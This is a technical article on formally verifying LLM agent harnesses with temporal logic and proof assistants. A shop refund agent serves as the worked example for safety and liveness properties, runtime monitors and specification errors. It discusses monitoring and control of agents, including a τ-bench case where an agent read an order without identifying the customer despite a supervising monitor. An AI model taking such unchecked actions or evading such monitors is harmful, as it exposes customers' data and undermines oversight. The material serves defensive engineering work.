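# Formal verification of LLM-based systems with temporal logic and proof assistants

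## What can be verified in a system built around an LLM

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, protocols and operating systems. In the past few years, researchers have begun to apply it to systems that contain a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes text and generates more text. In these systems, ordinary software turns parts of the generated text into actions, such as a database query or a payment.

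The software around an LLM can be verified because its source code has a fixed meaning. Where every action has to pass through that software, a proof about it establishes limits on what the whole system can do. Nobody can yet prove that the LLM's text will be right. Most of the tools for verification come from temporal logic and proof assistants. Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about the order of events in time. Proof assistants are programs in which people, and lately LLMs, build proofs that a small checker verifies step by step.

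### A refund agent

A customer-service agent for an online shop serves as the running example. An agent is an LLM running in a loop: it proposes an action, software carries the action out, and the result goes back to the LLM as new input. This agent has four tools, which are functions it can ask the software to run. `identify_user` looks up a customer by email address, `read_order` returns the contents of an order, `pay_refund` sends the money back, and `refuse_refund` records that the shop has turned a request down. The shop has three requirements:

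- R1: the agent must identify the order's owner before it reads the order.
- R2: an order gets at most one refund.
- R3: every refund request eventually gets a refund or a refusal.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a similar agent serve simulated customers of a shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which write to the database. A rule close to R2 lets a customer return or exchange a delivered order only once. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a breach of R1 in a τ-bench case where a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives the order number. The agent called the order-lookup tool without first establishing who was asking, and passed the details on, even though it was supervised by DynaGuard, a system in which a second LLM judges the first one's output against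 a written policy.

### From generated text to effect

Kamath and colleagues describe a system built around an LLM as three components. The LLM is a function from strings to strings. The tool runner stores the state of all the tools, such as a table of orders, and executes calls against it. The runtime parses the LLM's output and formats the tools' results for the LLM. The tool runner and the runtime together make up the harness, the ordinary software around the LLM.

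Suppose a customer asks for her money back on order 1042. The harness sends the LLM the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and the LLM returns a string. If the string contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the harness parses it into the name `pay_refund` and the argument 1042, and adds the call to the LLM's next input. The tool runner then executes the function on the stored state, which produces an output and a new state. Only this step changes the shop's records. The harness appends the output to the LLM's input and the loop starts again. When the LLM returns text without a tool call, the harness sends the text to the customer and the run ends.

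Between parsing and execution, a refund is only a name and a number in the harness's memory. No money has moved yet, and a few lines of code can still stop the refund.

LLM providers document the same division of labour. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an exchange in which the LLM emits a structured request, and the developer's code runs the operation and sends the result back with the next request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar exchange. Anthropic also lists an exception for some tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's servers. Those calls usually reach the developer's code only after the tool has returned its result, so a check in the shop's harness would come too late. The exception doesn't apply to the four refund tools, which all run in the shop's code.

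Whether anyone can prove that the system follows a rule depends largely on whether the rule is enforced in code or only stated in the LLM's instructions. In τ-bench, the database changes only through deterministic Python functions, which enforce some of the rules. For example, a payment method that is not in the customer's profile always produces an error. Other rules exist only as instructions to the LLM. In the airline version of the benchmark, the free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the LLM fills in how many bags the customer has to pay for, and no code checks the number.

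### Why proof stops at the text

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, but most of the properties that matter in a reply have no precise definition. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) points out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. The same is true of politeness and of whether a summary of a returns policy is fair. Verification is also difficult because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. An LLM generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of twenty tokens. Existing tools for verifying neural networks target networks that map each input to one fixed output, and they cannot handle a long series of random choices in which each depends on the ones before.

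BEAVER itself comes closest to being an exception. Given one prompt and a check that a program can run on the finished response, it computes bounds on the probability that the response passes. It explores the most probable continuations first. At any moment, the lower bound is the total probability of the complete responses that have passed so far, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of those that have failed. Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on five LLMs of 4 to 70 billion parameters, with checks for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. The bounds are sound, which sampling a few hundred responses can't guarantee. They would still be of limited use for the refund agent, because the prompt changes with every message a customer sends, and because the result is a probability, while a shop that adopts R2 wants it to hold every time.

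Measuring how often an LLM follows the rules has the same limit, because the result covers only the cases tested. Kamath and colleagues found that, without any guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the tool-use policies 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. Later LLMs may well score higher, but their scores would still cover only the tested cases.

### Why it can start at the harness

*Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) defines a harness as the deterministic apparatus around an LLM and places its boundary where non-deterministic output enters deterministic code. A real harness probably can't be strictly deterministic, because requests time out and two conversations can access the same order at once. But a proof only needs code with a known semantics, meaning rules that fix the possible results of each statement. Harness code meets this requirement, while an LLM's weights,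 for practical purposes, do not.

The LLM is then an unknown in the proof. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats it as an adversary that may emit any request the interface lets through, and leaves its weights, training data and sampling out of scope. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a similar threat model, in which the agent may misunderstand the task, follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document, or attempt arbitrary actions. A theorem under these assumptions can state that the harness never pays twice for the same order, whatever strings the LLM returns. The theorem still holds if the LLM is replaced, because the proof doesn't rely on any property of a particular LLM.

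*Tether* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to show that a policy's seven invariants, conditions that must be true in every state the system can reach, hold after any finite sequence of actions the policy allows. *Agenra* (2026) gets closer to the code that runs. A Python program forwards each tool call to a core written in Lean, which checks the call against the state of the task and deducts it from a quota before the tool runs. The proofs establish properties of the same functions that the core executes, but the Python program and the behaviour of the outside tools must be trusted.

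These guarantees do not cover what the agent tells the customer. The refund agent can satisfy R1 and R2 and still say that a customer's money is on its way when the harness has just blocked the payment. The LLM also judges whether a free-text message amounts to a yes when the τ-bench policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return. To prove anything about consent, a shop has to collect the confirmation outside the chat, in a form the harness can read, such as a button click.

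### Traces, specifications and formal models

A trace is the sequence of events that one run produces, here mainly tool calls and their results. For each event, Kamath and colleagues record the tool, its arguments, the relevant stored state just before the call, and the output. The stored state is needed because a call to `read_order` with the argument 1042 does not show whose order 1042 is.

A specification states precisely which traces or states are acceptable. R1 to R3 are not yet precise enough. R1 doesn't say whether an email address is enough to identify somebody, and R2 doesn't say whether two partial refunds count as one. When Kamath and colleagues wrote down the τ-bench counterpart of R1, they had to state that the customer lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that the customer returned by the lookup owns it. R3 differs from the other two because it requires an event, while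 they forbid one. A request that has waited an hour has not violated R3, because the answer may still come. Temporal logic can express such differences exactly with its operators for "always" and "eventually".

A formal model is a mathematical description of the system, usually a state machine, that leaves out some details of the real code. *A High-Level View of TLA+* builds one from an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible steps. For the refund agent, the state might hold which customer each conversation has identified and which orders already have a refund. The model would leave out currencies, email formats and the wording of replies. Lamport writes that no such description is completely accurate, and that each is good or bad for the purpose it was written for.

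### The methods and where they come from

Testing runs the real code on chosen inputs. It can exercise the whole system together, including the LLM and the payment provider. It can reveal faults, but it cannot show that the untried runs are free of them. Lamport considers testing a poor way to find design errors, especially in concurrent systems. For example, two conversations about order 1042 might both read the status "not refunded" before either issues a refund, and a test suite will trigger that timing only by luck.

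Model checking automatically explores the reachable states of a formal model and either produces a trace that breaks the requirement or reports that none exists. It can determine whether every run of the formal model meets the requirement, usually at a small fixed size (two customers and three orders, for example), but it cannot establish anything about code that departs from the formal model.

The requirements that model checkers check go back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Until then, the theory of correctness mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, which an operating system is not supposed to do. Pnueli treated an execution as a sequence of states and reduced correctness to two notions: invariance, meaning that a property always holds, and eventuality, meaning that one situation is eventually followed by another. His example of eventuality,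 that an operating system eventually grants every request, is the same requirement as R3 in another setting. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (Lamport, 1991) carried the idea further by expressing both the program and the property as formulas in a single logic. The program satisfies the property exactly when the program's formula implies the property's formula. Lamport's language TLA+ grew out of that logic, and engineers mostly use it with the model checker TLC.

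Deductive verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check code against annotations, in which the programmer states what must be true before and after a function runs. For `pay_refund`, these might be "this order has no refund" before and "this order has exactly one" after. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver, which looks for values that would violate them. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the obligation holds, as *Schwarz* (2026) explains for a system in which an LLM agent works on the proofs. A deductive verifier can establish that a function meets its annotations on every input, but not that the annotations describe what the shop wanted. The solver also sometimes fails to prove a true obligation.

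With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person and a computer produce a proof together. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* (Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk) describes a wide range of such collaboration, from a computer that only checks a detailed human proof to a powerful prover that needs occasional guidance. Proof assistants can be used to establish almost any statement that has a mathematical proof, including statements about systems of unlimited size. However, somebody has to find the proof, and the result applies only to the formal definitions used in it.

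Trust in a proof assistant depends on keeping the part that must be correct small. Robin Milner developed the first LCF proof checker at Stanford in 1972, according to Gordon's history *From LCF to HOL*. Complete proofs soon filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. Milner's solution, described by Paulson (2022) in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, was to make theorems a protected data type in the successor system. Values of that type can be created only by applying the rules of the logic, so the program can discard the proof and keep the theorem. Rocq instead stores the full low-level proof, which an independent and much smaller program can check again.

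It hardly matters whether a person or an LLM wrote a proof if a proof assistant checks it. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), an LLM agent writes proofs for Rocq and succeeds on 44.29% of one set of lemmas about programs. Rocq's kernel rejects faulty proofs, so the LLM's errors waste time but don't make the result unsound. An LLM also helped write the Lean proof in *Tether*, which uses the long-established method of showing that the property holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it.

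### Three questions about any result

If a team says it has verified its refund agent, one question is whether the specification is right. Paulson warns that a proof means nothing if the definitions or the theorem statement are wrong, and he considers this a major concern whenever the subject is a real-world problem rather than mathematics. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* excludes the same risk from its guarantee. If the policy permits an unsafe action, the monitor will allow it.

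Another question is whether the design or the code meets the specification. Model checkers, deductive verifiers and proof assistants are used to answer it, and most of the technical literature is about this question. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They gave seven of the nine principal empirical claims the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Those grades apply to measurements of how well the methods work in practice. A theorem checked by a proof assistant's kernel does not need replication, but the system it describes may not be in use.

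The proof still leaves open whether the shop's running harness matches its formal model. The two may differ from the start, or begin to differ a month later, when a developer adds a fifth tool without updating the proof.

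## Temporal requirements on an agent's actions

R1, R2 and R3 all concern the order of events in a run of the refund agent. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, can express each as a formula that is either true or false of any given trace.

To keep the formulas short, we consider only order 1042 and describe each event by which of five propositions (true-or-false statements) hold of it. `ident` is true when `identify_user` returns the owner of order 1042. `read`, `pay` and `refuse` are true when the agent reads that order, refunds it or refuses the refund, respectively. `request` is true when the customer asks for a refund, which she does by pressing a button, not in free text. A trace is a sequence of positions, numbered from 0, each with its set of true propositions.

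### The operators and their meaning

An LTL formula is either a proposition or a combination of smaller formulas, φ and ψ, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and the temporal operators. A formula is true or false at a position. A proposition is true at position i if it belongs to the set at i, and the ordinary connectives work as usual; φ → ψ, for example, is false only where φ is true and ψ is false. The temporal operators look at other positions:

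| Formula | Name | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| `X φ` | next | φ is true at i + 1 |
| `φ U ψ` | until | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1 |
| `F φ` | eventually | φ is true at some j ≥ i |
| `G φ` | always | φ is true at every j ≥ i |
| `O φ` | once | φ is true at some j ≤ i |

Next and until are the only basic future operators. `F φ` abbreviates `true U φ`, and `G φ` abbreviates `¬F ¬φ`, since φ is always true if its negation is never true. Since (S) is the past counterpart of until, and *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) uses it to define "once" as `true S φ`. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0.

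The until operator, `φ U ψ`, is stronger than the English word because it requires ψ to become true at some point. This makes `¬read U ident` too strong a translation of R1, since it is false if a customer asks about opening hours and never gives her email address. Weak until, `φ W ψ`, does not require this and is also true if φ stays true forever.

### What changes at the end of a trace

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system, but a customer's chat ends. In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi defined LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates formulas on finite traces. Most of the definitions in the table still apply, as long as j ranges only over positions that exist. The difficulty is "next", because the last position has no successor. *LeanLTL*, a library for temporal logic in Lean by Vin, Miller and Fremont, provides both of the usual solutions.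 At the last position, strong next, written X here, is false and weak next, written Xw, is true, whatever φ is.

Some familiar equivalences then fail. `¬X φ` and `X ¬φ` always agree on an infinite trace, but at the end of a finite trace `¬X φ` is true and `X ¬φ` is false. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) points out that the logic can therefore refer to the end of a trace with `¬X true`, which holds only at the last position. Other formulas change their meaning. On an infinite trace, `G F p` requires p to be true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires only that p is true at the last position, because `F p` must hold there too and no later position exists.

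Another option is to make every trace infinite by repeating its last element forever, as *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) does for programs that terminate. This works when the elements are states but not when they are events, because a conversation that ends with a refund would become one that refunds the same order endlessly.

### R1 to R3 on two traces

The three requirements, for order 1042, are:

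- R1: `G(read → O ident)`
- R2: `G(pay → Xw G ¬pay)`
- R3: `G(request → F(pay ∨ refuse))`

Each begins with G, so the trace satisfies it exactly when the part in brackets is true at every position. In a good trace, the customer asks, and the agent identifies her, reads the order and pays:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | `request` | `ident` | `read` | `pay` |
| R1, in brackets | true | true | true | true |
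| R2, in brackets | true | true | true | true |
| R3, in brackets | true | true | true | true |

Most of these cells are true because the "if" part is false. Only three need checking. For R1, the agent reads the order at position 2, and `O ident` is true there because the identification happened at position 1. For R2, the refund comes at position 3, the last position, so the weak next is true. With a strong next, R2 would fail on this trace just because the refund was the final event. For R3, the request at position 0 must be answered at position 0 or later, and the refund at position 3 answers it.

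In a bad trace, the agent reads the order too early and pays twice, and the customer leaves after a second request:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | `request` | `read` | `ident` | `pay` | `pay` | `request` |
| R1, in brackets | true | **false** | true | true | true | true |
| R2, in brackets | true | true | true | **false** | true | true |
| R3, in brackets | true | true | true | true | true | **false** |

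R1 fails at position 1 because `O ident` requires an identification at position 0 or 1, and the one at position 2 comes too late. R2 fails at position 3 because there is a next position, and the second refund makes `G ¬pay` false there. R3 holds at position 0 because the refund at position 3 answers the first request, but it fails at position 5, where there is a request and nothing after it.

### Safety and liveness

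The three failures differ in when they become certain. After `request` and `read`, no later action by the agent can put an identification before the read. After the second `pay`, no later event can undo the breach of R2. However, a single further event, a refusal, would have repaired the unanswered request at position 5.

A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can repair. Alpern and Schneider based two definitions on this idea. They treat a property P as a set of infinite executions:

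- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a bad prefix. In symbols, for every σ ∉ P there is a finite prefix α of σ such that αβ ∉ P for every continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if bad prefixes don't exist. For every finite α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

R1 and R2 are safety properties. R3 is a liveness property, because adding a refusal to the end of any finite trace makes the trace satisfy R3. Alpern and Schneider call the same requirement guaranteed service and list it as an example of liveness. Researchers who work on agents use the term "safety property" more loosely. Dantas and colleagues, for example, apply it to any temporal-logic formula about a plan, which would include R3.

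Many requirements are neither pure safety properties nor pure liveness properties. The faulty translation of R1, `¬read U ident`, combines a safety property (no read before the identification) with a liveness property (the identification eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given P, let S contain every execution without a bad prefix for P, and let L contain every execution that either belongs to P or has a bad prefix. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every finite execution has a continuation in L. If the finite execution is bad, all its continuations are in L, and otherwise it has a continuation in P, which is also in L. An execution in both S and L has no bad prefix, so it must be in P. The split matters in practice because the two parts need different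 proofs. To prove the safety part, one shows that every step preserves an invariant, while for liveness one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot do so for ever, such as the number of checks left before the agent must answer.

"True" and "false" are too coarse for judging R3 while a chat is still going on. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts for an unfinished trace: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied and currently violated. R3 is currently violated after a request and currently satisfied after the refund. Its verdict becomes final only when the session ends. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, likewise postpone checking "eventually" requirements until the end of the trace. Safety properties don't require this wait. Xiao and colleagues prove that a complete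 trace violates a safety property exactly when the verdict on some prefix was permanently violated, so checking during the run gives the same result as checking afterwards.

A deadline turns R3 into a safety property. With `ans` short for `pay ∨ refuse`, "answered within two steps" is `G(request → ans ∨ Xw(ans ∨ Xw ans))`, and each extra step adds another nested `Xw`. The formula's bad prefixes end in a request followed by two events without an answer. The good trace above violates the formula because its answer comes at the third step, but it satisfies the three-step version. The weak next matters here too, because if the customer closes the chat one step after her request, a strong next would make the formula false, although the trace has no bad prefix because the answer could still have come in time.

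A deadline measured in steps also depends on what counts as a step. In Xiao and colleagues' system, only the agent's own actions take up positions in the trace, so a customer can't use up the deadline by sending more messages.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor checks each proposed action against a policy before the harness carries it out. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a monitor can enforce nothing beyond safety properties if it sees only the steps of the current execution and can only stop it. Because the monitor sees a single execution, the policy must apply to each execution separately. The monitor can't observe later steps, and the execution may end at any moment, so it can't let an unacceptable prefix pass on the chance that later events will repair it. It also has to intervene after finitely many steps. Any execution it rejects therefore has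 a bad prefix.

Schneider describes these monitors as automata that run alongside the program. For R1, the automaton starts in "not identified", which allows every event except `read`. `ident` moves it to "identified", which allows every event. For R2, `pay` moves the automaton from "unpaid" to "paid", which has no transition for another `pay`. If the automaton has no transition for the proposed step, the monitor stops the agent before the step happens. A shop can enforce both rules by running both automata.

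A monitor of this kind can't enforce R3. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it can't make him deliver, because he can stop acting.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, as deadlines show. "Answered within 60 seconds" is a safety property because it has bad prefixes, but the monitor cannot keep time from passing. "Answered within k steps" is enforceable, because at the last step the monitor can block everything except a refund or a refusal. If the LLM proposes neither, no further step takes place and the rule is not broken. The step limit therefore makes R3 enforceable by letting the agent satisfy it without answering the customer.

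When most harnesses block a call, they return an error and let the LLM try something else instead of ending the run. Schneider notes that letting the run continue doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. If Kamath and colleagues' system finds no compliant call after a set number of attempts, it returns a harmless error call, which keeps the trace compliant.

A monitor that blocks every refund also enforces R2. To exclude such solutions, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a monitor to be sound (its output always obeys the policy) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of any execution that already obeys the policy). They then study monitors with more powers, which can suppress an action while reporting success to the program, or insert actions of their own.

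Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions until they form a valid whole and then release them together. For example, suppose every refund must have an entry in the audit log. This rule isn't a safety property, because a refund without an entry breaks it only until the agent writes the entry. The monitor can still enforce the rule by holding back the refund until then. Ligatti and colleagues call a policy a renewal property if an infinite execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. They show that this method can enforce every renewal property, provided that doing nothing is valid and that software can decide whether a finite execution is valid.

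R3 falls outside this class once requests overlap. Suppose the agent eventually answers every request, but a new one always arrives before it has answered the previous one. The infinite trace satisfies R3, but at every moment after the first request at least one customer is waiting, so the monitor can never release what it holds. Ligatti and colleagues give the same counterexample for a program that must close every resource it opens. They also warn that a monitor can't pretend to carry out an action whose effect depends on the outside world, such as sending an email and waiting for the reply. Similarly, if the monitor holds back a refund payment and reports success, the LLM may promise the customer money that nobody has sent.

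In practice, the shop can have the harness insert a refusal or pass the case to an employee shortly before the deadline. Because the harness acts on its own timer, this works even for a deadline measured in seconds, as long as the harness keeps running. However, the harness is then no longer transparent, because it can refuse a refund that the agent would have paid one step later.

### Orders and users as variables

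So far the formulas have concerned one order, but a shop has many. With a single `pay` proposition for all of them, R2 would allow the shop one refund in its entire history, and in R3 a refund to Ben would count as the answer to Ana's request. Separate propositions for each order would solve this, but new orders arrive every day, so nobody can write the list in advance. The formulas need variables. R1 becomes:

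`∀o G(read(o) → ∃u (owns(u, o) ∧ O ident(u)))`

The agent may read an order only if it has already identified at least one user who owns that order. If the rule instead required the agent to have identified *every* owner, the agent could look up an order number that doesn't exist, because there would be no owners to identify.

With several customers, the scope of the trace also matters. R1 has to apply to one conversation at a time. If the trace covered the whole shop, Ana's identification on Monday would allow a stranger to see her order on Tuesday. R2 has to apply across conversations. If each conversation had its own trace, two conversations could each pay one refund for order 1042 without breaking the rule. The shop can evaluate R2 on a trace of all its refunds, or add a proposition that the harness reads from the order's stored status.

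Amounts of money raise another problem because, as Vin and colleagues point out, LTL treats a comparison between numbers as an opaque proposition. "The refund is under 50 dollars" implies "the refund is under 100 dollars", but LTL represents them as two unrelated propositions, so no proof in the logic can use the implication. Extended logics replace these propositions with formulas of arithmetic or another theory.

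Arithmetic in formulas makes it harder to reason about all possible traces. For plain LTLf, software can always determine whether any trace satisfies a set of rules, and if none does, the rules contradict each other. The problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), and NP-complete if the traces have bounded length, so the worst cases are slow. Once formulas contain arithmetic, the search may run for ever, so LeanLTL users must do the harder proofs themselves. Checking one recorded trace remains easy, because all the values are known. Xiao and colleagues evaluate each comparison at the current event, which leaves a plain LTLf formula, and Elkoussy and Perez replace the variable with each value that occurs in the trace.

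### Requirements that compare traces

LTL describes correct behaviour as a set of sequences. Branching-time logics such as CTL describe a tree of possible continuations, and can express that from every state the agent can reach, *some* continuation leads to an answer. No LTL formula expresses this property. It is worth checking in a shop with strict rules, because the rules might leave a conversation with no permitted way to finish. Probabilistic logics such as PCTL add probabilities, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the agent answers within ten steps". Checking such a formula requires the probability of each step, which for an LLM in open conversation can at best be estimated from samples. R1 to R3 need neither branching-time nor probabilistic logic if the proof lets the LLM return any string.

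Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent's reply must reveal nothing about other customers' orders. An ordinary LTL formula could express a ban on printing other customers' order numbers, but a reply can leak information without mentioning an order. For example, "Delivery takes two days" leaks information if the agent says it only when Ben has bought the last camera in stock, but not if the agent would have said it anyway.

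No formula about single traces can express the rule that the agent must not reveal to Ana whether Ben has ordered. Suppose some formula φ did, where each trace records whether Ben has ordered and what the agent tells Ana. An agent that always promises two-day delivery reveals nothing about Ben, so all its traces satisfy φ. The same is true of an agent that always promises one-day delivery. A third agent promises two days if Ben has ordered and one day if he hasn't. It breaks the rule, because Ana can tell from its reply whether Ben has ordered. But each of its traces is also a trace of one of the first two agents, so all its traces satisfy φ, and φ therefore doesn't express the rule.

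According to *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013), Clarkson and Schneider coined the term hyperproperty for requirements of this kind. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the permitted systems. Branching-time logics don't help, since they too refer to only one path at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, therefore added variables for whole traces to LTL. In the resulting logic, HyperLTL, the shop can write:

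`∀π ∀π′ (G same_input(π, π′) → G same_reply(π, π′))`

For any two traces π and π′, if Ana's messages and orders are the same throughout, the replies are also the same, whatever Ben has done. This is a form of noninterference, a standard requirement in computer security. One can check it by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as a single system. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that ordinary LTL is enough for this combined system.

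For an LLM that samples its tokens, the formula is too strict, because two runs with the same input can differ for reasons unrelated to Ben. Generalized noninterference is less strict. For any two traces, it requires a third that combines Ben's orders from the first with what Ana sees in the second. But no finite set of observed traces can refute it, since the missing trace may appear in a later run. An agent that says "two days" 99% of the time when Ben has ordered and 1% of the time when he hasn't would also satisfy it, because the property doesn't depend on how likely each reply is.

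A monitor sees only one trace, so it can't enforce either version. Schneider observes that monitors meant to stop information flow do so by enforcing a stricter safety property. R1 gives some protection, because the agent can't read Ben's order before it has identified Ben. But Ana could type in Ben's email address, and a tool that reports stock levels would still reflect his purchase. The shop could allow one verified customer per conversation and pass the LLM only text from that customer's own records. If the LLM also carries nothing over from other conversations, its replies can't depend on Ben's orders, but the agent can no longer tell Ana whether the camera is in stock.

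## Whether a formal specification says what was meant

Verification tools check whether a system meets its specification, but not whether the specification says what was intended. A formula may not mean the same as the English rule it stands for, a rule may be missing, or a formula may hold only because the event it restricts never happens. The tools can still report success in each case.

### Three faults in the refund agent's rules

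Suppose a developer writes R1 as follows:

`∀o G(read(o) → ∃u O ident(u))`

Without `owns(u, o)`, this formula only requires the agent to have identified somebody, not necessarily the order's owner, so it allows Ana to give her own email address and then ask about Ben's order. The formula is still syntactically valid and looks like a fair translation of "identify the customer before reading the order".

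In the version for a single order, the same fault would not be visible in the formula. `G(read → O ident)` is right if `ident` means that `identify_user` returned the owner of order 1042, but wrong if it means only that the lookup found a customer. Somebody therefore has to check the definitions of the propositions too, since they are part of the specification.

A missing rule is harder to notice. Suppose the developer gives `pay_refund` a second argument, the account that receives the money, because some customers have changed their cards. R1 to R3 don't mention accounts, so an agent that refunds Ana's order to a stranger satisfies all of them. If the shop wants refunds to go back to the account that paid, it needs a fourth rule:

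`∀o ∀a G(pay(o, a) → paid_from(o, a))`

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives a small example of the same fault. A function called `inc` subtracts one from its input, yet it is provably correct if the specification requires only that it take and return an integer.

R2 illustrates the remaining fault. `G(pay → Xw G ¬pay)` holds if the agent never pays, and the other two rules don't require a payment either. Under R1, an agent that refuses every request never has to read an order, and R3 accepts a refusal as an answer. The shop could therefore prove all three rules for an agent that always responds with `refuse_refund`. Each formula matches its English sentence, but the shop never wrote down its assumption that the agent would sometimes pay. A naming error can have a similar effect. If the harness logs refunds as `refund_paid` but `pay` is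 defined as `pay_refund`, then `pay` is never true, and R2 holds whatever the agent does.

### How well people and LLMs translate requirements

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate LTL into English, translate English into LTL, and decide whether a trace satisfies a formula. People made mistakes in all three tasks, but most often when translating English into LTL, which is what writing a specification requires. The 29 researchers had all seen LTL before, yet they made errors similar to the students'. The project started after a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor the audience noticed.

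LLMs can also write the formulas, and several studies measure how well they do it. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, and Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested translation into TLA+. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had LLMs turn plans into state machines and LTL formulas for a model checker. The results range from 8.6% to 96.3%, mainly because the studies count different things as correct:

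| Study | What the LLM writes | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Starting state and goal in PDDL | Equivalent to a reference answer | 24.8% (GPT-4o), 34.2% (fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B) |
| Balyo and colleagues | Goal in PDDL, or a statement that PDDL can't express it | Matches a reference or convinces an expert; for inexpressible goals, the LLM says so | 92–96% (six LLMs) |
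| Bisharat and colleagues | TLA+ specification | The model checker TLC accepts it | 8.6% (open-weight LLMs, best prompt), 26.9% (GPT-5) |
| Ramani and colleagues | State machine and LTL formula | The resulting verdict on the plan is right | F1 of 96.3% (GPT-5) |

Dantas and colleagues rely on results from the Planetarium benchmark when they call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. In that benchmark, the LLM reads an English description of a puzzle, such as a set of blocks to restack, and a file that defines the possible actions. It then writes the puzzle in PDDL, a planning language. Because the same puzzle can be written in PDDL in many ways, Zuo and colleagues convert the LLM's answer and the reference into graphs, add facts that the goal implies but doesn't state, and test whether the graphs have the same structure. Of GPT-4o's answers, 94.4% were solvable, meaning that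 some plan reaches the goal given in the answer. But about 70% of its answers described a solvable puzzle other than the one in the English text. A test that checked only whether a planner finds a solution would have counted them as correct.

The figures probably overstate how often the LLMs misunderstood the text, because many errors came from adding object types, which PDDL files often contain, to puzzles that don't use them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The figures are also for LLMs from 2024.

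Balyo and colleagues got much better results with LLMs from 2025, but on a different task, in which the LLM was given a formal description of the domain and wrote only the goal. Employees of their company supplied 90 goals, 45 of which PDDL could not express in the given domain. Each LLM still wrote a formal goal for two to four of those 45. This error would be dangerous for the shop, because the LLM returns a plausible formula instead of reporting that the rule needs information the harness doesn't record. Balyo and colleagues had revised their prompt after earlier versions failed, so their figures reflect a tuned prompt.

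Bisharat and colleagues took 26 specifications from a public TLA+ collection and asked LLMs to recreate them from their English comments. They call a specification semantically correct if TLC accepts it, but TLC checks it only against the properties in a configuration file, not against the comments, so a correct description of the wrong protocol could pass. Many of the failures don't show whether a specification matches its comments either. Under three of the four prompting strategies, none of the open-weight LLMs' specifications passed, and Bisharat and colleagues attribute at least 97% of these failures to infrastructure problems, such as modules that TLC couldn't find. GPT-5, which they tested with one of these strategies, produced 26 specifications that parsed. Of these, 7 passed TLC, though the same problems may have lowered the number that passed.

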